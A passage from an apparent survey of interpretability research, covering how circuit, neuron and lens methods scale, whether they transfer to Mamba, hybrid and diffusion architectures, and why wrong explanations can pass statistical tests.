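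A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives, at token i, to the previous token. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. Trott selected the highest-scoring head in each model at 16 points in training. The study used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds at each size.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at about the same point in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all of them explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, this attention started slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because any two curves that rise once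 at about the same time will correlate strongly.

The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, so retraining the same design on the same data can move a component. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the study doesn't establish that they have the same function.

### A multiple-choice circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

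*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the usual methods still work in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a task that the smaller models in the same family can't do. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The smaller model did slightly better (32%) when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so part of its difficulty was in matching an answer to its letter. The researchers studied only this matching step in Chinchilla, not how the model determines which answer is right.

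They first looked for components that directly raise the score of the correct letter. The logits are a sum of contributions from all the components, apart from a rescaling that the researchers held fixed, so one run of the model gives every component's contribution. To find how much a component favours the correct letter over the others, they calculated

net effect = contribution to the correct letter − average contribution to A, B, C and D

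If a head adds 2.0 to A, the right answer, and 0.4 to each of the other three, the average across all four is 0.8 and the net effect on A is 1.2. Over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive effect. The researchers then patched in the activations of these 45 components from a prompt with a different right answer, which recovered most of the model's performance on that prompt's answer.

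The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched individually, and Lieberum and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for this. Later parts of the model may compensate for the change, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. They identify that letter using information that other heads, called content gatherers, carry from the text of the correct answer. Content gatherers also appear in the Colored Objects circuit in GPT-2 medium, where they have a similar function.

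Lieberum and colleagues then tried to determine what information the correct-letter heads use. A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read. On ordinary questions, they could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads perform worse. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, so that "B" means "second item".

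To test this, they changed the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or using different separators made no significant difference. With random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute. The heads apparently use both list position and something specific to the letters A to D.

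The methods for locating components therefore worked in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, at least for the last steps of one task. The explanation of what those components compute held only for the usual format. Tests on that format alone would not have revealed this limit, because the simplified heads did as well as the originals on it.

### Attribution graphs in a production model

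In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in commercial use. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, to stand in for the model's MLPs. For each prompt, they then built an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the output. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento.

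The researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as insight, so it isn't an accuracy rate. The published examples come from the successful cases, though tests such as the California swap independently support them. On the other prompts, the method at least failed visibly, which is less dangerous than producing a clear but wrong graph.

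According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully decomposing models into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Two reasons are that the need to investigate misbehaviour is growing and that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change doesn't show that attribution graphs fail in larger models, and Anthropic still reads activations in production models, for example with the natural language autoencoders tested on Claude Opus 4.6.

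### Are newer vision models easier to read?

Larger models might be easier to interpret if they have room to give each concept its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image classifiers. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images.

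The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each model and asked people to predict what activates them. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The example images were either photographs or synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. At least 63 people passed the quality checks for each model, and 30 saw each unit.

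People were right about 80% of the time with photographs for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in all nine models, although researchers had developed them to explain units.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to predict in the first test often weren't in the harder one.

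The study covers a narrow range of model sizes by current standards, and only two methods of explaining a unit. A better method might reveal an advantage for larger models that these two missed.

### The case for reading single neurons

Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron here is a hidden unit between the two matrices of an MLP. Many researchers switched from neurons to SAEs because single neurons often respond to apparently unrelated things, which the researchers attributed to superposition.

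Cammarata argues that most of these cases have ordinary explanations. One is that what a neuron detects expands in related steps during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another is faulty network design. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with at least 99% in the new version. Further versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

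Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. This figure and the 90% come from different models, tools and definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much models have changed. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job, and treats it as a rough guide.

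That flexibility is a serious problem for the claim. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the best-known example of a confusing neuron, which responded to both cats and cars, detected a V shape common to both. This may be right, but an imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two things. The article also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be partly right, since a short description of each neuron would still leave most of the interactions between neurons unexplained.

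### Testing the neuron descriptions

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it can predict when the neuron is active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. A second model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, much like the first round of the image experiment. A harder test would use passages that resemble the description but don't activate the neuron.

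The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neurons. This result is better evidence than the 95% figure because it tests whether the descriptions capture what the rest of the model uses from the neurons.

Weak activations matter less, at least on average. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the many small MLPs, or experts, in a layer. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts each token used, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. A small average rise could hide larger effects on rare behaviours.

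inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this sparsity holds at other sizes. The study covered 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share fell with size. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which is still far above the 7.8% that Goodfire reported for its one model. But the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Larger models are thus sparser in relative terms, yet anyone trying to explain a single prediction has far more neurons to read.

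In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic also found neurons more readable than earlier work had suggested. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for prompts on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the last of the four Gospels. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different measure from Cammarata's 90%, so the two results support each other only loosely.

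Neurons also have some practical value. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs, and used the neurons to trace circuits. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

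Readable neurons wouldn't make the whole model readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that MLP neurons probably aren't in superposition, partly because it would create too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. If so, methods that split up the residual stream may still be needed even if Cammarata is right about neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, says that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether interpretability techniques apply to those labs' unpublished architectures, though at least some of the techniques probably do.

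### Which sizes and tasks have researchers tested?

Comparisons that vary size while holding most other things fixed reach only 2.8 billion parameters for circuits in Pythia and 410 million for differences between seeds. The counts of how many neurons matter go up to 35 billion, but they don't measure whether anyone can explain those neurons correctly. Above that, the evidence is mainly single cases such as Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, and Cammarata's preliminary results for the very largest open models. Fitted tools can also fail in large models, as the probes for harmful prompts did at around 70 billion parameters.

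The tasks are also short. Most of the circuit studies examine a single next token after a sentence or a question, and none covers the long software tasks that current models carry out as agents. Researchers can only test whether a mechanism recurs on tasks that both small and large models can do, which excludes abilities that only large models have. Small models offer no findings to transfer for those abilities, so researchers have to rely on the method working in the large model, where nobody has an independent account of the right answer.

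## Do methods built for transformers work in other architectures?

An interpretability method can depend on design details that vary even among transformers. The logit lens, which reads a prediction from a model's intermediate layers, worked well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later transformers. Recurrent and diffusion models differ from GPT-2 far more than those transformers do.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

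A transformer turns its final activation into next-token scores in two steps. It rescales the activation (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, W_U. The logit lens applies these steps to the activation h from an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W_U

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an intermediate activation differs from the final one by the sum of what the later layers add. The logit lens treats that sum as zero. In GPT-2, the predictions it decodes from successive layers move fairly steadily towards the final prediction.

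Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured some tokens over others throughout the text. In most layers, its average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B.

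The logit lens can give wrong results on earlier layers because later layers may add a large constant to every activation. It can also fail because layers can store the same information along different directions. Suppose the final layer represents "Paris" by the first entry of a vector and "Rome" by the second, while an earlier layer does the opposite. An activation of (0, 2) in the earlier layer then means "Paris", but the logit lens decodes it as "Rome".

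The tuned lens corrects for both causes by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

In the example, A would swap the two entries, giving (2, 0) and the right reading. Belrose and colleagues fitted A and b to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output, without changing the model's weights. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Tool reuse also succeeded when a lens fitted on LLaMA-13B was applied to Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence.

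The tuned lens's readings are harder to interpret because its trained map may perform some of the later layers' computation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) therefore uses the logit lens to measure how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. Belrose and colleagues found that directions with a large effect on the tuned lens tended to have a large effect on the model too. Even so, a correct reading at an early layer doesn't show that the model has finished working out its answer.

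### Models with a fixed-size memory

The running state that Mamba and RWKV use in place of attention has a fixed size, however long the text is, and they update it at each token. The central part of a Mamba layer, called a selective state-space model, computes

h(t) = A(t) h(t − 1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t)

Here x is the input, h is now the state, and y is the output. A sets how much of the old state to keep, B sets what to write into it, and C sets what to read from it. Mamba computes B, C and the strength of the decay in A from the input, so it can keep some tokens and forget others.

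If the state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the inputs 4, 0 and 2 give states of 4, 2 and 3. The first input still contributes 1 to the last state, but the model can no longer access it separately. A Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and a gate that multiplies the output. RWKV uses a different recurrence. Both architectures have a residual stream, so methods that only read or change its activations can run on them.

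### Steering, lenses and probes without attention

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three methods built for transformers. It compares Mamba-2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset, so any difference is more likely to come from the architecture.

The steering vectors were computed from multiple-choice questions in the usual way. Steering changed the probability of the target answer by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and it hardly affected several behaviours, including flattery and refusal. It changed some behaviours less in RWKV-v5 7B than in Llama-2-7B, though its effect in RWKV was more consistent across layers. The researchers had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because the state compresses everything the model has read. Changing the state did affect behaviour, but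 combining this with ordinary steering added only a little. All these figures come from the best layer for each behaviour, so they may overstate the effect of steering at a layer chosen in advance.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV-v4, and its predictions improved with depth, as in transformers. However, Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens, so the lenses returned the input token in its earliest layers. Someone who didn't know this could mistake that result for a prediction that the token would repeat.

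For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes still found the right answer on hard questions with Bob. Across 11 tasks, the average AUROC of six probing methods ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 in Mamba and from 0.66 to 0.75 in BTLM. (The paper's summary lists one BTLM figure as 0.52, but its task-by-task results average 0.71.) On two of the tasks, the probes were close to chance in both models. A detector that used the probe outputs to tell Bob prompts from Alice prompts did slightly worse in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

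The methods in this study transferred with almost no adaptation. But the study compared only one matched pair of models, which is too few to conclude that probes generally work better in Mamba. It also did not examine circuits, which depend more on a network's components.

### A different route to the indirect object

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for a circuit in Mamba-370M using prompts with three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and then Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, so the answer is "Lucas". The model was about 96% accurate.

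Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers treated whole layers as components. They could still run EAP and ACDC because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. They also changed EAP to score each edge separately at each token position.

Layer 39 of the model's 48 layers stood out in several experiments. One experiment stopped every layer from moving task information between tokens by feeding activations from a contrasting prompt into its convolution. It then restored the layers one at a time, choosing the one that helped most each time, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set of restored layers. Layer 0 had seemed just as important as layer 39 when ablated, but it was in only 18% of the sets, so it seems mostly to process each token separately.

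In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name forward by one position before the state-space part reads it. A researcher who examined the state-space part only at the name positions would probably have concluded that it didn't use the names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested the shift by subtracting a name's average activation from the activation one token after the name and adding another name's average. This changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions could replace one another but were much less compatible with those from the last two, so earlier layers must already have marked a name as repeated.

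Layer 39 sends the information it has gathered to the final token. Removing its connections at all other positions reduced the discovered circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the names shift, how the earlier layers mark repetition or how the later ones produce the answer. The experiments are good evidence that circuit methods can find important parts of Mamba, but they don't yet show whether the complete algorithm matches the one in GPT-2 small.

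### Recovering attention from a recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, found a way to compute attention-style maps for a network without attention. In the one-number example above, the last output is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 3. The numbers 0.25, 0.5 and 1 show how much each input contributes, much like attention weights. In general, the weight of token j at position i is

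α(i, j) = C(i) · A(i) · A(i − 1) ⋯ A(j + 1) · B(j)

In Mamba, every channel in every layer has its own set of attention weights. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads per layer. Ali and colleagues average the weights over channels, which makes the maps readable but hides any differences between channels.

They then compared maps from a vision Mamba and a vision transformer. The simplest Mamba maps matched object outlines better than the transformer's raw attention did, with 67.6% of pixels correct compared with 59.7%. A version that also used gradients did worse than its transformer counterpart, at 74.7% against 79.3%. Matching an outline is weak evidence that the classifier used the object, as the earlier experiments on saliency maps showed.

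A second test blacked out parts of each image in order of their scores. Mamba usually lost more accuracy than the transformer, whether the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring parts were blacked out first. Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches, so the test can't show which network has better maps. The researchers warn against using such test scores to rank architectures. The weights also describe only the state-space part of a layer, not the convolution or the gate.

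### Repairing relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a model's output score among the parts of each earlier layer, working back to the input. Its conservation rule requires these shares, called relevance, to add up to the same total in every layer. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) began with a basic form of LRP that multiplies each input by its gradient, and found that three components of Mamba break this rule.

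The simplest case is the gate, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If both equal x, the output is x², which is 9 at x = 3. The gradient is 6, so the input receives a relevance of 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output. The fix treats half of the product as a constant when calculating the gradient, which reduces the relevance to 9.

The second component is SiLU, an activation function that multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. The repair treats σ(x) as a constant. The third is the state-space part, where A, B and C depend on the input, and the repair holds all three fixed. These changes alter only the backward calculation, not the model's output.

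The researchers tested the maps on a vision Mamba by removing parts of each image and tracking the score of the predicted class. They compared removing the parts with the lowest map values first with removing those with the highest values first. A larger difference between the two results means a better map, and random maps give a difference of about 0.

| Method | Score on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Input times gradient, no repairs | −0.02 |
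| Integrated gradients | 1.22 |
| Ali and colleagues' gradient-based maps | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP without the state-space repair | 0.14 |
| MambaLRP without the gate repair | 4.02 |
| MambaLRP without the SiLU repair | 4.62 |
| MambaLRP, all repairs | 4.72 |

Without the repairs, the method still produces a map for every image, but the maps do no better than random ones on this test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call all three repairs essential, though nearly all the improvement depends on the state-space repair, and the SiLU repair adds very little. Conservation alone wouldn't show that the maps are right, because a method can preserve the total while assigning it to the wrong pixels. The removal test provides separate evidence, but it has the usual drawback of using images unlike those in training.

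### Steering the state-space part

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built on the attention-style maps to steer Mamba, aiming to improve its performance rather than change its attitudes. They first looked for a layer that seemed to force information through too few parameters, which in Mamba-130M was layer 20. They then used the maps to form weighted sums of the hidden states and picked the parts of these sums that varied most across texts. Finally, they multiplied the selected activations by 5 or 2, depending on how much accuracy fell when they removed each one.

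Across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, performance rose by an average of 8.27%. The researchers chose the settings on general text and did not adjust them for each benchmark, so the gain is useful evidence of transfer across tasks. It is weaker evidence for their explanation that the method relieves a bottleneck. They describe a small number of dominant subspaces, but they selected 668 of 768 in Mamba, and amplifying most of a layer could help for other reasons.

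### Hybrid and mixture-of-experts models

Many newer language models combine attention with recurrent layers, so analyzing only one kind of layer can miss part of the mechanism. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tests how 12 hybrid and ordinary models answer two-step questions. In one prompt, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the office, and the question is where the ball is. In a second prompt, Alice is in the garden, and Bob's location has the position in the list that Alice's had in the first.

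The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt. If the activation holds the finished answer, the model should favour "office". If it holds only the intermediate result, "Alice", the model should look her up in the second prompt and favour "garden". If it holds a position in the list, the model should favour Bob's location.

In every model, the activation changed from holding mainly "Alice" to holding the answer at a layer with attention. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, only 4 of the 52 layers have attention, but they accounted for 95% of this change on the main task. Recurrent layers carried "Alice" to those attention layers. After the layer where most of the change happened, "Alice" had less influence on the answer, or none, yet a linear probe could still read the name in all 12 models. The probe correctly showed that the activation contained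 the name, but a researcher could easily have mistaken this for evidence that the model was still using it.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the attention memory and the recurrent state of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 separately. With only the attention memory, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact information, and with only the recurrent state they kept none. However, they kept the language of the reply 70% to 80% of the time with only the recurrent state, and only 1% of the time with only the attention memory. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) also found that removing attention from Qwen3.5 harmed retrieval more, while removing the recurrent layers harmed general text prediction more.

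Retrieval failed completely without attention, but that result may overstate how separate the roles of attention and recurrent memory are. In four of seven hybrids, Kale and colleagues found that changing a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the model answering with the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7. They replaced one natural memory with another, whereas deleting a whole memory puts the model in a state that never normally occurs. The two results needn't conflict, because the models and tasks also differed.

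There is less evidence on circuits in mixture-of-experts models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that circuits are harder to find in these models because of the number of possible routes through the experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) treats a whole expert as the unit to explain, and finds that experts specialise in narrow tasks. Working with whole experts would leave fewer parts to describe, but it wouldn't explain the calculation inside each one.

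### Looped and diffusion models

Before producing a token, the transformer Huginn-3.5B runs the same four blocks repeatedly, then prepares the output with two final blocks called the coda. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reads Huginn's activations on 100 arithmetic questions with the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first passes each activation through the coda.

Whether the logit lens or the coda lens returned digits depended on the block. After the fourth block, the coda lens returned digits, while the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships" for the same activation. After the first block, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". "Friendships" is obviously useless, but someone could mistake "answer" for a sensible early stage of reasoning. Lu and colleagues conclude that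 researchers must check a lens at each layer. Using the best block for each lens, they found little evidence that Huginn works through arithmetic step by step, though they acknowledge that their tools could miss it.

Diffusion language models start with hidden or corrupted text and fill in all the positions over many steps. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two of them, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to decide whether to use activations from masked or visible positions, a choice that doesn't arise in ordinary language models. They also had to choose which positions to steer at each step.

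Replacing an early layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes improved the diffusion models' predictions. In ordinary language models, this replacement nearly always makes predictions worse, so researchers judge the SAE by how much worse they get. An improvement is harder to interpret, because the SAE could cause it by changing the activations instead of copying them accurately.

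Steering with SAE features often scored higher in the diffusion models than in similar ordinary models, especially in the deepest layers. But the diffusion models were steered again at each of 30 steps, so the advantage may come from the repetition rather than from better features.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found that steering with the same strength at every step reduces text quality, because different properties form at different times. In the small diffusion model MDLM, half of the change in topic features had happened after 2% of the steps, and half of the change in sentiment after 23%. In Dream, all the properties formed in the last quarter of the steps. Steering mainly at the steps where a property was forming gave a better balance between control and quality on seven tasks. This timing has to be measured again for each model.

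### What the methods take for granted

These cases show what each method needs from a network, and what can go wrong when the network doesn't provide it.

| Method | What it assumes | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Every layer represents tokens as the last layer does | Unrelated words from Huginn's fourth block |
| Tuned lens | A linear map can translate each layer's activations into a prediction | Input tokens in Mamba's early layers |
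| Probe | One activation vector contains the property, and the model uses it | "Alice" remains readable after losing her influence |
| Steering vector | The same change helps wherever it is added | Lower text quality in diffusion models |
| EAP and ACDC | The network divides into parts whose outputs add up | No attention heads to test in Mamba |
| Attention map | The output is a weighted sum of earlier tokens | Mamba's gate and convolution are missing |
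| LRP | Its rules conserve relevance through every component | Doubled relevance at Mamba's gate |

Probes and steering vectors needed the least adaptation because they only read or change a network's activations, but they also reveal the least about how the network reaches its answer. Circuit analysis and relevance propagation follow the computation more closely, so they need more changes when an architecture computes differently.

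### Should methods be independent of architecture?

Some researchers want methods that work on any architecture. They argue that the most capable future systems may not be transformers, which would make transformer-specific methods less useful. If a method works across architectures, they also take that as modest evidence that it describes the algorithm a network has learned, not just the components that implement it.

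Others think this matters little. They argue that the hard problem is understanding any fluent language model at all, and that a second architecture will be much easier to understand. Safety might also require only one interpretable model at each level of ability, as long as people can justify using that one.

The Mamba studies give some support to the second view, since researchers adapted most of the methods within about a year of the architecture's release. Researchers had also already adapted circuit analysis from image networks to transformers. But adapting a method is easier than confirming its results. Researchers found the shifted names in Mamba and the conflicting lenses in Huginn only because they ran extra checks suited to those designs. Hybrids are already in use, so studying other architectures is no longer just preparation for a distant replacement for transformers. The argument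 that one interpretable model is enough holds only if developers choose that model even when a less familiar design is cheaper or more capable.

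## Why do wrong explanations pass the tests, and what would expose them?

Many of the wrong answers described so far passed a reasonable test before they were exposed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces such failures to a few common causes and proposes remedies from statistics. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

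### A random network that seems to detect sentiment

The paper repeats the salmon experiment with a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then checked whether the principal components of each layer correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some did, with p-values below 0.05. When there is no real relationship, about one test in 20 still gives a correlation at least that strong by chance, so 200 tests would give around 10 meaningless correlations. A probe trained on the same activations also did better than guessing.

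The correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple tests, but the probe's accuracy needs another explanation. A random network still produces different activations for different words, and words such as "awful" occur mostly in negative reviews. A probe can therefore predict a review's sentiment from these activations, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four problems:

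- Estimation error: the result would change with a different sample of prompts, random seed or setting. The uncorrected correlations in BERT are an example.
- Misspecification: none of the explanations that the method can give fits well, as when a single steering vector has to represent examples that point in many directions.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
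- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures one thing and reports another, such as treating a readable property as one that the network has computed.

The paper presents non-identifiability, where the evidence fits several explanations equally well, as the deepest problem. Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with a random network reveals many mismatches, but neither helps with non-identifiability. The paper supports this with arguments and small examples, not a count of published failures, so it remains unclear how many real mistakes each problem causes.

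### Too little evidence, or too many mechanisms

Non-identifiability has two sources. One is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. If harmful training prompts also have a distinctive style, a probe can separate them from harmless ones by either harm or style. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own.

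To address underspecification, the paper recommends restricting the explanations a method can give, for example by limiting a probe's capacity. But restriction isn't always enough. Schwarz's detectors for harmful prompts were about as restricted as a probe can be, and better training data helped them more.

Overdetermination requires more varied experiments on the network. The paper illustrates this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to zero. The table shows the outputs of the network and three possible circuits.

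| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | X = 0, with A forced to 1 | X = 0, with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network perfectly, so the usual faithfulness score can't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats the two alike can break it. Forcing each component to 1 distinguishes the circuits because only the one with both components then matches the network. This is activation patching, using a replacement value from an input where X is 1.

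Adding experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly. In a real model, though, researchers don't know in advance which experiments will distinguish between those explanations. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the backup heads take over the copying only after the Name Mover Heads stop working.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a behaviour meets the standards that interpretability researchers use. They trained MLPs to compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation.

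Researchers examined two strategies for explaining a network. One finds a circuit and then interprets its parts, and the other starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Neither gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network even when the researchers intervened on it, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activations.

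One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit is high only when both its inputs are high. The unit computes AND if high means "true", but it computes OR if high means "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. A network's algorithm can also be ambiguous, because two algorithms can always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. For example, to check that exactly one of two statements is true, a network could check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. It could instead check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and combine the results.

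*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible candidates remained even when a circuit had to be both faithful and as small as possible. It also reports finding such explanations for random networks. Nobody can list every explanation for a language model, so these results don't show how many explanations a typical language-model behaviour has.

Having several explanations is sometimes harmless. The copying circuits in Pythia differed from run to run, but their edges were largely interchangeable. A claim about what those circuits do can therefore be right even if it is wrong to call one particular edge essential.

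### Maps that can fit a random network

An explanation that starts from an algorithm needs an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only linear maps. MIB scores it by the share of swaps that produce the predicted result, also called interchange-intervention accuracy.

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that this approach can find an algorithm even in a random network if nothing restricts the map. Such a network usually has a different activation for each input, so a sufficiently flexible map can itself identify the input from its activation, calculate the variable and produce a replacement activation that leads to the desired answer. High accuracy then shows only that the activations distinguish the inputs and can change the output.

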